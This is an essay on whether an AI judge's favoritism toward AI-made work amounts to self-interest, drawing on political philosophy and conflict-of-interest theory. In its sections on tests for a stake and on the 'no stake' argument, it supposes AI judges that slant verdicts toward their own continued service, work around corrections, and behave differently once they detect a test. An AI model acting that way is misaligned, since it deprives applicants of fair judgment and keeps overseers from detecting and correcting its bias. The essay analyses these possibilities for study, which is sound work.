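# Whether an AI Guardian's Favoritism Toward AI Is a Form of Self-Interest

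## Delegated guardians and AI favoritism

AI favoritism is an AI system's tendency to prefer work or claims from AI over equally good ones from people. It became a practical concern when organizations began using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays, screen job applicants and check the output of other models. Human officials who favor their own kind often stand to gain from it, and political thinkers have long looked for ways to stop them, but an AI system that favors AI may have nothing to gain. Whether its favoritism is still a form of self-interest, or only resembles one, affects how far people should trust such systems with decisions about money, jobs and disputes.

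### Why guardians are supposed to be disinterested

A delegated guardian is a person, body or AI system that holds power to decide for others because it is expected to decide better or more fairly than they would. A small example is a panel that awards research grants. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives larger ones: central banks, constitutional courts, regulatory agencies and international organizations, all of which hold authority that voters never gave them directly. According to Rost, such delegation works because the legislature or the electorate can watch the body, assess its performance and take the power back.

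The political theorist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for a stronger claim, that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern outright. He rejected it because guardians would need both knowledge and virtue, and he thought each requirement was practically impossible to meet. A guardian can also have knowledge without virtue. It may know exactly what would serve the public but use that knowledge to serve itself, and greater knowledge then makes matters worse.

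The classic treatment of the problem is Plato's *Republic*. His rulers, the original guardians, go through years of tests in which their teachers expose them to hardship, fear and pleasure to see whether they keep believing they must do what is best for the city. Plato also removes their opportunities for private gain. They may not own anything beyond necessities or handle gold or silver, and they eat at a common table on a fixed allowance. He argues that once they acquire land, houses and money of their own, they will turn from helpers of the citizens into their enemies and masters. The translator Paul Shorey calls this communism "primarily a device to secure disinterestedness in the ruling class."

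Plato's remedy in *The Republic* is to deny guardians private wealth and to require that they love the city. Socrates, the main speaker, says that people are most likely to love what they believe shares their interests. The ideal guardian therefore has no interests that conflict with the city's and also cares how the city fares. An indifferent ruler could meet the first condition but not the second.

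Later constitution-makers relied less on selecting good rulers and more on outside checks. *Federalist 57*, a 1788 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution, answers the charge that members of the new House of Representatives would come from the class with least sympathy for ordinary people and would sacrifice the many to the few. It argues that a constitution should first find rulers wise enough to see the common good and virtuous enough to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office, because the virtue they had when appointed may not last.

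An AI system seems to start with an advantage here, because it has no land, relatives or old age to provide for and would lose nothing under Plato's restrictions. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a theoretical paper on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act on human values), reports that some people propose letting AI govern partly because it is independent of individual interests and so can judge more neutrally. The paper grants this argument some truth but objects that such independence does not make AI neutral, since the training data and the measure of error that training reduces both bias what a system picks out as important.

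Albania's government has already used the argument from disinterest politically. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI avatar called Diella, which the government said would help fight corruption in public spending. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar as saying, "I have no personal ambition or interests either." The line was prerecorded, so it is not evidence about the system behind the avatar, but it shows which argument the government expected to persuade people.

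A year later, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) that prosecutors were investigating officials of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders in return for bribes. There was no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself, and its role in public tenders was still under development. The affair therefore doesn't show how an AI minister would decide, but it is a reminder that people with ordinary interests build and operate any such system.

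### How a language model acts as a judge

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to calculate how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Engineers set the parameters by training the model. In the first stage, they run it over an enormous body of writing, much of it by people, and adjust the parameters little by little so that its predictions come closer to the words that followed in the text.

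After that stage, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, makes it into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate. They also have it generate answers, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another language model, or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of software runs. Post-training produces much of a chatbot's recognizable manner, including its tidiness and even tone, and many of its habits of evaluation, because the same process shapes both what the model writes and how it assesses writing.

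An AI judge is a language model that someone uses to score, rank or choose between pieces of work or claims. The user supplies the criteria and the material, and reads the verdict from the text that the model produces. There are three common arrangements:

- Scoring: the model receives one piece at a time and returns a number, for example out of 100.
- Pairwise choice: the model receives two pieces and names the better one. Careful users run each comparison twice with the order reversed, because the order alone can change the answer.
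- Ranking: the model receives a whole batch and puts it in order, or the user assembles an order from many pairwise choices.

A judge's bias can be easier to notice in pairwise choices than in scores. If a judge adds a point or two to one sort of text, its scores will look like ordinary variation. When it chooses between pieces of nearly equal merit, the same small bias can decide almost every comparison, and anyone who counts the results will notice it. Saying that an AI judge "prefers" something means only that its verdicts tend to favor it, whether or not the model wants or enjoys anything.

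### A grant program with an AI judge

Suppose a foundation has money for 20 grants and receives 200 applications. It uses an AI judge to score each one out of 100 against published criteria, and it funds the top 20. Some applicants wrote every word themselves, while others submitted text that a chatbot wrote from their notes, with or without changes.

Two of the applicants want to monitor pollution in a river, and their plans are equally sound. One wrote her application unaided, and the other wrote his with a chatbot. A fair and expert reader would give each of them 80. The AI judge gives her 80 and him 82. The cutoff is 81, so he gets the grant. Nobody instructed or bribed the judge to favor AI-written applications, and it receives none of the money.

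The example depends heavily on the assumption that both applications deserve 80. A chatbot can improve an application. If it made his plan clearer, and clarity is one of the foundation's criteria, then he earned the extra points. The judge shows favoritism when the chatbot's help raises the score without improving the application's merit. Establishing this in a real program would require a measure of merit that does not depend on the judge, which is hard to get for grant proposals because expert readers often disagree.

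Even a real lean of two points would leave most of the 200 outcomes unchanged, because applicants far above or below the cutoff would get the same result anyway. It would change outcomes near the cutoff, where the foundation most needs a fair judge because the candidates barely differ in merit.

### Four kinds of favoritism

Several different tendencies could explain the two extra points, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

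The judge may be showing self-preference, which means rating its own model's output above equally good output from other sources. This would explain the favoritism if the foundation's judge and the applicant's chatbot were the same model, and if the judge gave extra credit only to text from that model.

An AI judge may instead favor its model family. Models that a company releases as a series usually share training data, methods and much of their style. The judge might then score an application higher because an older or smaller model from the same company drafted it. Whether this counts as favoring "itself" depends on what a model's self is, which is an unsettled question.

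The judge could have a wider tendency to favor AI-made work in general. In that case, the applicant could have used any company's chatbot and still gained his two points. Researchers have found signs of such a preference in several models. It would disadvantage everyone who writes without AI, including people who cannot afford it or whose employers forbid it.

Finally, a judge may favor AI agents that are parties to its decision. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose one of the 200 applications comes from an agent that runs a small monitoring project and asks for money to pay for computing. If the judge treats that application more generously because the applicant is an AI, it is favoring the applicant, regardless of how well the application is written.

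Evidence for one of these tendencies is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A judge that favors all AI-written text will also favor its own, so a test that compares only its own text with human text cannot show self-preference in the strict sense. The tendencies also benefit different parties. When a judge favors AI-written text, the grant still goes to a person who used a chatbot. Self-preference would help the customers of one company, and perhaps the company. An AI receives the grant only when the applicant is an AI agent, and even then the money may belong to whoever operates the agent.

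### Self-interest or bias

There are two accounts of the judge's lean in the river case. On the first, it resembles class interest, a stake (something to gain or lose from a decision) that members of a ruling group share and that shapes how they use their power. AI systems are beginning to hold power over people, and they give better treatment to what resembles them, which looks like the way earlier ruling groups favored their own. On the second account, the lean is bias without a stake, a systematic slant in judgment from which the judge gains nothing. Training left the model with a preference for a certain kind of prose, and it applies that preference to grant applications much as a badly set scale adds the same few grams to everything on it.

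If a judge's favoritism toward AI is self-interest, it should grow when more depends on the verdict, and the judge should favor whoever can benefit it. The judge might also find a new way to favor AI after its operators block an old one. If the favoritism is only a bias, it should depend on features of the text, whatever happens afterward. Operators could then measure the bias and correct for it.

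People who find it reassuring that the judge has no stake have this second picture in mind. Others reply that the applicant still lost her grant, even if the judge gained nothing. They add that a bias can do more damage in AI judges than in people, because the members of a human panel have different biases, which partly cancel out. If a hundred foundations use the same model, an applicant whose style it disfavors faces the same bias at all of them.

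The question has become more pressing because people are proposing to delegate larger decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at Meta and OpenAI have publicly opposed this prospect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task.

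Amodei's objection to AI government does not depend on whether AI judges are biased. In the post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he compares the argument for AI government to the one advocates of autocracy have made since antiquity, and argues that better or faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He and his critics may both accept narrower delegations. Allocation is a difficult case for his distinction, because software could run the grant program from start to finish, but the program also determines who gets money. Mills notes that a 2024 essay by Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. In such an economy, a leaning like the one in the river case would affect people's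 incomes.

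## What it means to have a stake in a judgment

The AI judge in the river case gave two extra points to the application that a chatbot wrote. Calling this self-interest means claiming that the judge had a stake in the result. Everyday speech is too loose to settle whether it did. People say that a judge "has an interest" in a case when she owns shares in one of the companies, when one of the parties is her friend, and sometimes when she just finds the legal question absorbing. Philosophers and legal theorists have separated these senses for other purposes, such as deciding what counts as harm, whether animals have rights, and when a doctor should turn down a consulting fee. Their definitions apply fairly well to AI judges, but they don't settle what could count as a gain for a language model.

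### Interests and wants

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted to define harm as the invasion of someone's interests, so he needed to define interest. He said that a person has an interest in a thing when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose depending on what becomes of it. Feinberg admitted that this definition is circular, because nobody could understand gaining and losing without already knowing what an interest is. He kept it because "stake", a betting word, brings out the connection between interests and risk. He later built his book *Harm to Others* (1984) on this idea of interest.

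Feinberg divides interests into welfare interests and ulterior interests. Welfare interests are interests in things that almost any life requires, such as health and enough money, and a person can have them without wanting those things. Ulterior interests come from long-range goals like writing a book, raising a family or advancing a cause, and a person has them only because he wants the goal. Feinberg uses "self-interest" for the harmonious advancement of all of a person's interests. People who accuse an official of self-interest usually mean, more narrowly, that the official's own stake influenced a decision.

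A person can want something badly without having a stake in it. Feinberg's example is football fans who have no money on the match. Many of them badly want their team to win, but few have an interest in its winning. A want creates an interest only if it is stable and deep-rooted, and only if the person can reasonably hope for its object and affect it by his own efforts. Feinberg grants that a fan's satisfaction at a victory is a gain of a sort, but he distinguishes being pleased because one has gained something from a "gain" that consists entirely in being pleased. So even if a language model had something like satisfaction when it read familiar prose, that alone would not give it a stake in who gets the grant.

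Tom Regan, a philosopher best known for defending animal rights, drew a related distinction between taking an interest in something and its being in one's interest. A smoker takes an interest in cigarettes, though they are not in his interest, and a child may take no interest in a vaccination that is in her interest. Regan called the first kind preference-interests and the second welfare-interests. His "welfare-interests" cover anything that benefits the individual, so the term is broader than Feinberg's. *Animal Ethics (Regan)* (2010) quotes his list of the traits that make a creature the subject of a life, which includes both kinds. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) connects the two, holding that life goes well for an animal or a person to the extent that the individual satisfies those preferences that it is in its interests to satisfy.

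Under Regan's distinction, an AI judge in the grant program that reliably picks machine-written applications has at most something like a preference-interest in them. The claim that the judge would benefit from their success needs separate evidence.

A person can also have a stake in how someone else fares, and Feinberg describes two ways this happens. In one, a gambler bets $50,000 that a sick man will recover, then pays for the best doctors to protect his bet. In the other, a parent loves a child so steadily that the child's welfare becomes part of the parent's own good. The political theorist Brian Barry excluded purely other-regarding wants from his account of interests, and described people who sacrifice themselves for others as letting their principles override their interests. Feinberg replied that it is plainly selfish to advance one's own children unfairly at the expense of the neighbors'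 children, and that Barry's view cannot explain why.

If Feinberg is right, an AI judge could have a stake in the success of other AI systems without receiving anything itself, but only if it cared about them in a lasting way or shared their fate. Feinberg calls the second kind of stake "pooled" interest, and finds it wherever circumstances force people to act together and share the risk of failure. Class interest, in which members of a ruling group succeed or fail together, fits that description.

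### Conflicts of interest, partiality and bias

Feinberg's definition identifies who has a stake, but it does not explain what is wrong with having one while deciding for others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson supplied the standard account for medicine. His *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of research. For public officials, *Conflict of interest in government* (Fung and Thompson) identifies it with the public interest. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends, family or students.

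Thompson considers most secondary interests legitimate unless they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. He adds that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other secondary interests, though it is no more corrupting. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, argues that the concept didn't need this framework because it had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson's account.

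On Thompson's account, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company has a conflict from that day, even if she never prescribes the drug wrongly. If the shares do distort her prescribing, she has committed a further offense, which may amount to negligence or dishonesty. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that draws on Thompson's work, adds that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that the decider may not be aware of the influence. A decider's sincere belief in her own fairness is therefore weak evidence that her interests had no effect.

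Besides "stake," the cases that follow need three terms:

- Self-interest is a decider's responsiveness to its own stake. The stake has to make a difference to the verdict, though the decider need not notice that it does.
- Partiality is giving one party more weight than the merits justify because of who that party is or how it is connected to the decider.
- Bias is a systematic lean in judgment, so that errors tend to fall on one side instead of scattering. The word covers leans of every origin, including those that self-interest and partiality produce.

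A decider can have a stake or a bias without having the other. An investigator can often establish a stake before the decider reaches a verdict, by looking at contracts and bank accounts, but a bias shows only in the verdicts themselves, usually in many of them.

### Five imperfect judges

The simplest case is the badly set scale, which has a bias but no stake, since no reading leaves it better or worse off.

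An examiner marks 200 anonymous essays and gives slightly higher marks to students who, like her, write in short, plain sentences. Her salary is the same whoever passes. She has a bias but no stake in the result, and she isn't partial to anyone, because she would give the same bonus to a student she disliked. People who think the AI judge merely has a taste for a certain kind of prose see it as something like this examiner. But suppose she had spent her career campaigning for plain English. Its success would then be one of her ulterior interests, and a high mark for a plain essay might advance it a little. She could give the same marks out of taste or self-interest, so we couldn't tell which it was from the marks alone.

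A referee who supports one of the teams is harder to classify. He resembles Feinberg's fan, who wants a result without having a stake in it. But an ordinary fan lacks a stake partly because he can do almost nothing about the score, and a referee can do a great deal. If the referee also makes his team's victory a settled personal goal, he meets Feinberg's conditions for having a stake, partly because of his power over the result. If he doesn't, he is partial without being self-interested. In one sense of "disinterested" that Feinberg recognizes, a judge must ignore her own interests and also avoid unfairly favoring one party when her interests are not involved, so someone with no stake can still fail to be disinterested.

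A scientist who takes fees from the firm whose product she assesses has an obvious stake. If the fee is the same whatever she finds, her stake is in getting the next contract, so Thompson treats a long consulting relationship as more serious than a single grant. The scientist's report may still be accurate, or even too harsh if she tries too hard to prove her independence. Thompson observes that when a professor has industry ties, people may discount even his criticisms of industry because they suspect him of overcompensating.

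In the last case, a parent judges a drawing contest that his daughter has entered. The prize is a ribbon, so he has no money to gain. On Feinberg's account he still has a strong stake, because her good is part of his, and if he favors her unfairly he acts selfishly. On Barry's account he is partial, but his own interests are not involved. The organizers can replace him without settling this disagreement. They only need to know that his verdict is likely to depend on whose drawing it is. Likewise, an AI judge that favors AI applicants because they are AIs would not be a fair judge between them and people, even if it gained nothing for itself.

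### Four tests for a stake

The cases suggest four questions to ask about a judge that leans toward one side.

One test, taken directly from Feinberg's definition, is whether the judge gains from the verdict. An investigator lists what would change for the judge under each possible verdict. The scientist's list includes future fees, and the examiner's is empty unless she has a cause to promote. The test requires some idea of what is good or bad for the judge, which is easy to give for people and very hard for language models.

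**Does the verdict move when the gain moves?** Having a stake and acting on it are different things, as the honest scientist shows. To tell them apart, an investigator changes what the judge stands to gain and leaves the work alone. A simple equation makes the idea exact:

score = merit + *b* + *k* × *g*

Here *b* is the fixed bonus that the judge gives to a certain kind of text, *g* is what the judge gains if this applicant wins, and *k* measures how strongly that gain affects the score. In the river case the merit is 80, and *b* alone raises the score to 82. Suppose the foundation tells the judge that its model will stay in service for another year if the chatbot-written application wins, and the same text gets 85. The extra three points would be evidence that *k* is above zero. If the score stayed at 82, the lean would look like a bias without a stake.

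The result needs a control because the announcement is part of the language model's input, and any added text can shift a score. The foundation should also try announcements of similar length and tone in which the consequence falls on something irrelevant, or in which a win for the chatbot-written application would take the model out of service. A judge that responds to its own gain should give that application a lower score in the second case. Researchers have begun to run experiments that vary consequences in this way.

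**Does the judge try another means when the first one fails?** Feinberg (1974) observes in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that a creature often wants one thing because it believes that thing will bring about another. Such a creature has a reason to try something else when the first means fails, whereas a habit just stops working. If the foundation had every application rewritten in one standard style, a bias toward chatbot prose should shrink or disappear. But a judge that was trying to get AI-assisted applicants funded might start to reward some other sign of AI help, such as the layout of the budget, or recommend that the foundation award more grants.

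This test can mislead if a judge has two separate biases. The judge may have liked both the prose and the budget layout all along, and the second bias becomes visible only after the foundation removes the first. A route counts as new only if the judge did not use it, or used it less, while the old one was open.

**Will the judge give something up for the result?** The gambler who bet on the sick man's recovery spent his own money on doctors, which showed that the recovery was worth something to him. An AI judge would have to give up something that its other behavior shows it pursuing, such as completing its assigned task. Lower accuracy is not enough by itself, because every bias lowers accuracy, including the scale's. A judge would provide stronger evidence if it gave up part of its task, or accepted a penalty that it otherwise avoided, only when doing so helped an AI applicant.

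Only the question about gain directly concerns whether a stake exists. The other three concern whether the judge behaves as though it had one. The scientist who writes a scrupulous report has a stake but shows no sign of acting on it. If a judge appeared to gain nothing but still adjusted its verdicts to their consequences, worked around obstacles and accepted losses to get its way, the investigator would naturally conclude that they had overlooked something the judge was trying to get.

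Thompson doubted that anyone could establish what motivated a particular professional. Trying would mean intruding on her privacy, and would probably fail anyway, since decisions mix many considerations and people are not always aware of their own motives. This is why conflict-of-interest rules are based on circumstances rather than motives. An AI judge removes some of these obstacles, because a researcher can give it the same application a thousand times and change one detail at a time. However, a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

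### Functional and felt stakes

A chess program sacrifices its queen to win the game, and it looks for another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. It has what one could call a functional stake in winning, because its behavior steers toward that outcome across changing circumstances, as if the outcome were good for it. But hardly anyone supposes that it minds losing. A felt stake also requires that the outcome matter to the one who has the stake, in the way that pain matters to a dog or disappointment to a person. Regan has this in mind when he writes of animals that "what happens to them matters to them."

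In a 1974 essay, Feinberg argues that all interests are made out of desires and aims, which require something like belief. A creature that wants food because it is hungry, for example, must at least register that this thing is food. In his view, a precious object such as the Taj Mahal cannot have rights, even though people may have a duty to look after it, because it has no wishes, aims, drives or tendencies and so no good of its own. He concludes that many of the higher animals have interests and that plants do not, despite their natural patterns of growth.

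He also considers a creature that came into existence already "wound up" to pursue some end, with no beliefs about that end. He denies that such a propensity would be a desire. Someone could say the same of a language model's trained tendency to favor certain text.

The essay distinguishes two meanings of "need," and the same distinction applies to "gain." A car needs oil to run, but an empty tank is not a misfortune for the car, whereas a child who needs a meal will be worse off without it. Similarly, the claim that a model "gains" from a verdict may mean that the verdict helps bring about something the system steers toward, or that it makes the system better off. The chess program gains from a good move in the first, functional sense, but philosophers dispute whether anything could be a gain for it in the second.

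Feinberg's condition is contested. Moosavi places Feinberg and Regan among the sentientists, who hold that only sentient beings have interests of their own, and contrasts them with biocentrists, who extend interests to every living thing, including trees and fungi. Biocentrists have had trouble explaining why a tree has interests and a car has none, since a car's parts also serve purposes. One answer is that the car's purposes come from its makers and users, so whatever is good for the car is really good for those people, while water is good for the tree itself. Language models are hard to classify this way because developers build them to serve customers, as with the car, but training can also produce tendencies that no developer chose.

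Others suspect that talk of a machine's ends is only a convenience. In *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, Attfield discusses Kaufman's view that people could always replace such talk with a purely mechanical explanation, and that they most readily stop talking this way about machines because the builders tend to understand the mechanism. Kaufman thinks plants are mechanisms too, and notes that on some views people are. So if a mechanical explanation rules out real ends for AI, it may rule them out for human guardians as well.

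The functional question is the urgent one for an applicant who loses her grant, because a judge that steered verdicts toward AI would be dangerous to her whether or not it felt anything. The felt question affects whether people owe the judge anything and whether "self-interest" is literally the right word for what it does. None of the four tests can answer the felt question, because three measure only behavior and the one about gain presupposes an answer.

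### Whether a language model could have either

What a language model could gain from a verdict depends partly on what kind of system it is. Its parameters do not ordinarily change while it scores applications, and it no longer receives the reward signals that shaped it in training. The conversation in which it gives its verdict may end a second later. But the verdict could affect whether an organization keeps using the model, or whether the model's text is used to train later models. An AI agent with a persistent memory and a long-running project could gain or lose more, since it may need money or computing power to finish the project.

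*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, makes the boldest case for AI interests. It argues that there is a significant probability that some existing AI systems can already be better or worse off. The paper focuses on language agents, which are language models equipped with software for storing memories and for making and revising plans. Many leading theories identify beliefs and desires by how they guide behavior, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing agents have states that guide behavior in the same way. According to some leading theories of wellbeing, a life goes better when more of its desires are satisfied, so an agent with desires could be better or worse off. They also argue that wellbeing does not require consciousness, which is the step their opponents are most likely to reject.

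*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, is more cautious. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have robust agency, which includes setting and pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. Either could be enough for a system's interests to matter morally. The paper stresses how uncertain both the science and the philosophy are, and concludes that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency.

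The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on features of living bodies, such as the constant work of staying alive, so greater intelligence alone would not produce it. If he is right and interests require feeling, a model running on ordinary computer hardware has no interests. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that a chatbot which talks about wanting to survive is best understood as playing a character. They point out that a system which only plays at self-preservation could still do real harm. They doubt that such a chatbot has a felt stake, but their account leaves room for a functional one.

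Even if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are entirely right, their argument would show only that an AI system has interests, not that it has an interest in this verdict. The human examiner has thousands of interests, and the marks she gives may affect none of them. An agent whose only lasting desire was to finish a map of a river would gain nothing if another river project won a grant with a chatbot's help. To show that the judge's favoritism is self-interested, someone would have to connect the success of AI-made work to something the judge wants or something that makes it better off.

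### The "no stake" argument

People who find it reassuring that an AI judge has nothing to gain are relying on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A decider acts from self-interest only if it has a stake in the outcome.
2. A language model gains nothing when AI-made work wins over work by people.
3. Its favoritism toward AI is therefore bias without a stake.
4. A judge with a bias and no stake is safer to delegate to than a judge with an interest in the result.
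5. People can therefore delegate to an AI judge with less worry than to a human guardian who favors his own kind to the same degree.

The claim that self-interest needs a stake follows almost directly from Feinberg's definition, so an opponent has to argue that the definition misses part of what people feared in human guardians. The obvious candidate is sincere class prejudice. An aristocratic judge may honestly believe that gentlemen make better witnesses, and may have nothing to gain from the case before him, while his verdicts keep his class in power. A defender of the argument can reply that the judge shares in his class's stake, and that people often don't notice this kind of influence on them. That reply saves the premise, but it also means that checking whether the judge gains from each verdict is the wrong way to look for a stake.

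Critics can answer the claim that models gain nothing by pointing to functional gains, such as continued use or influence over the training of later models. They can add that the stake may belong to someone else, most plausibly the developer, whose customers benefit when a judge prefers the developer's prose. Supporters reply that continued use is a gain for a model only if something in the model steers toward it or would be better off for it, and that a developer's profit belongs to the developer, not the model. Tests that vary the consequences of a judgment bear directly on the first reply. The second reply raises the question of how much it matters that a judge has no stake if its developer has one.

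Concluding that a judge has a bias but no stake is too quick if it overlooks partiality. A referee whose personal goals don't depend on the match has no stake in Feinberg's sense, but he responds to which team committed the foul. That makes him different from the scale and from the examiner with a taste for plain prose. Partiality is still bias in the broad sense, so the conclusion may be formally correct, but it misleads if people take "bias" to mean a fixed error that an engineer can subtract. An AI judge that favored AI agents because they were AI agents might adapt to disguises and corrections in ways that a judge with a taste for tidy paragraphs would not.

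The claim that bias is safer than self-interest is the weakest part of the argument. In its favor, nobody can bribe a judge that wants nothing. A fixed bias should also stay the same after someone measures it, whereas an interested judge has a reason to evade correction. However, Thompson's criteria for the severity of a conflict of interest give mixed results when applied to bias. He asks how likely improper influence is, how much harm it would do, how widely the consequences would spread, how much discretion the decider has and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions. An interested official may resist temptation, while a biased judge's bias affects its decisions every time the relevant feature appears, at every institution that uses the same model.

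The usual safeguards also work less well against bias. Disclosure, divestment and recusal all depend on identifying a stake before the decision, and a judge with no stake has nothing to disclose. Anyone looking for its bias has to examine its verdicts, and Thompson warns that people affected by professional decisions are often in no position to judge whether those decisions are sound. The woman who lost the river grant would see a score of 80, which was correct. To discover the bias, she would need to know that an equally good plan had received 82.

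## How class interest corrupted human guardians

Class interest is the stake that members of a ruling group share. It differs from bribery, in which an official breaks the rules for money, because members of the class often make the rules and can profit without breaking any. Nobody needs to organize it, and many of the people who serve it are honest. The AI judge in the river case also broke no rule and took no bribe, so if its favoritism resembles any kind of human corruption, that kind is most likely class interest.

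### How a ruling group closes itself off

The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) worked out much of how class interest corrupts guardians by studying English lawyers. According to Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* (2006), Bentham at first blamed the poor state of English law largely on lawyers' ignorance and deference to authority. He changed his mind while studying the rules of evidence, a project he began in 1803. The courts excluded some of the most informative kinds of evidence, but they made exceptions to each exclusion for reasons that would have justified abolishing it. Bentham concluded that the rules survived because lawyers profited from them.

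Judges had long been able to pay themselves a fee at each step of a case, so they invented more steps. Other lawyers earned money from the same steps. Bentham called the whole profession a partnership, "Judge and Co.," with the judges as managing partners. He reckoned that every shilling a lawyer gained cost his client a pound (twenty shillings), because the lawyer kept only part of what the client spent. Each partner had his own reason to leave a profitable rule alone, so they did not have to conspire.

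Members of a class can favor one another only if they can recognize one another. Plato tried to stop his guardians from favoring their relatives by making it impossible to know who the relatives were. Besides banning private property, he had the guardians hold partners and children in common. In the *Republic*, he argued that guardians without separate households would share the same pleasures and pains, and would not tear the city apart over what is "mine" and "not mine." Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that parents and children would recognize each other anyway, because children look like their parents. He cited geographers' reports of a people in Libya who held wives in common and assigned each child to a father by likeness. An organization that removes names from applications faces the same difficulty if a judge can recognize the source from the style.

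A class lasts longer if its members decide who may join. In the myth Plato wants citizens to believe, a god mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into farmers and craftsmen. The rulers' chief duty is to watch for these metals in the young. They must demote their own children without pity if they lack gold, and promote gifted children from the lower classes. Aristotle doubted that this would go smoothly, since those who transferred the children would know whom they were moving and where.

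English judges faced no such duty. The principal judgeships went only to former advocates, so a new judge had usually spent decades earning money from the system he was about to run, and his friends were still earning money from it. Bentham's ally James Mill extended the point to elections. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on the “sinister interests” of those who wield political power*, he argued that if a small group chooses the people's representatives, it will choose people who promote its own interests.

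The members can then weaken anyone outside who might correct them. Lawyers wrote all the books on legal procedure and praised it in them, and their jargon made the subject so obscure that few outsiders tried to investigate it. When someone proposed a legal reform in Parliament, MPs asked whether the lawyers approved, and the proposal went no further if the lawyers objected or kept silent. Bentham compared this to asking Napoleon to approve a plan for the defense of London. Some politicians were also lawyers, and Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on how the interests of the many* quotes his description of them as having two sinister interests "in the same breast," one as lawyers and the other as rulers.

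Schofield recounts that in trials for political libel, the authorities weakened the jury as an independent check by using special jurors, who received a guinea for each trial and could lose the work if they displeased the person who selected them. Bentham noticed that a judge had little reason to take a bribe or delay a case through laziness, because the public could blame him. Delays that were part of the procedure were safer for him, since no living judge was responsible for them.

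Plato's remedy may even make a class interest more likely. It removes everything that could set one guardian against another, and so gives the guardians a common way of life that no other citizen shares. Aristotle thought this would create two hostile states in one, with the guardians as "a mere occupying garrison." He also considered it dangerous for the same people always to rule, and preferred that equal citizens take turns in office. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that the guardians control the city but get no enjoyment from it, like hired soldiers who work for their food. Socrates answers that the aim is the happiness of the whole city, not of one class. But if the guardians came to agree with Adeimantus, they would share a grievance and could act on it by force, since only they would be armed.

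Plato saw the risk that guardians would prey on citizens. He compares such guardians to sheepdogs that turn into wolves, and relies on both education and poverty to prevent this. Yet Socrates declines to say that the education he has described is good enough, insisting only that the guardians must have the right one, "whatever it is."

### How members come to believe in their own advantage

Bentham called an interest sinister when one part of the community could advance it only by sacrificing the greater happiness of the rest. In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, he distinguishes four causes of bad opinions and bad conduct. A person may reason badly, take over an error from other people (adoptive weakness or prejudice), or consciously pursue a sinister interest. An interest may also distort his judgment without his being aware of it, and Bentham calls the result interest-begotten prejudice.

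Bentham's account of lawyers shows how this kind of prejudice can grow. He thought they had developed a general tendency to mistake the injustice that profited them for justice. Earlier judges had made rules that served the profession, and later lawyers learned to equate justice with following them. People outside the profession took their opinions on law from lawyers, so they tended to agree. A judge's reputation then depended on how closely he followed the rules, and a conscientious judge who wanted to be known as just would apply them with particular care. Bentham added that members of a group pay more attention to one another's opinion than to the public's, so shame restrains them less than it would a person acting alone.

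It can be very hard for outsiders to tell a hypocrite from a sincere believer. In *The Book of Fallacies*, Bentham asks whether politicians who defend abuses with bad arguments are dishonest, weak-minded or both. He finds the question difficult but says that fortunately the answer doesn't matter, because each failing tends to produce the other. He may have dismissed the question too quickly, since a hypocrite knows what he is hiding and might confess or change sides, while a believer will pass on his prejudice to students in good faith.

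Bentham observed that the ruling few pursue the interest of the many wherever it appears to coincide with their own. A judge with a sinister class interest may therefore decide most cases well, so anyone checking for bias has to look at cases where the interest of the judge's class conflicts with that of the public.

Class interest often works through sincere belief, so an AI judge could truthfully report that it wants nothing for itself and still give verdicts that serve a group's interest. But defenders of AI judges can use Bentham's categories to reply that a model could acquire a preference for AI-made work from its training text, much as a person acquires an adoptive prejudice, with no interest behind it.

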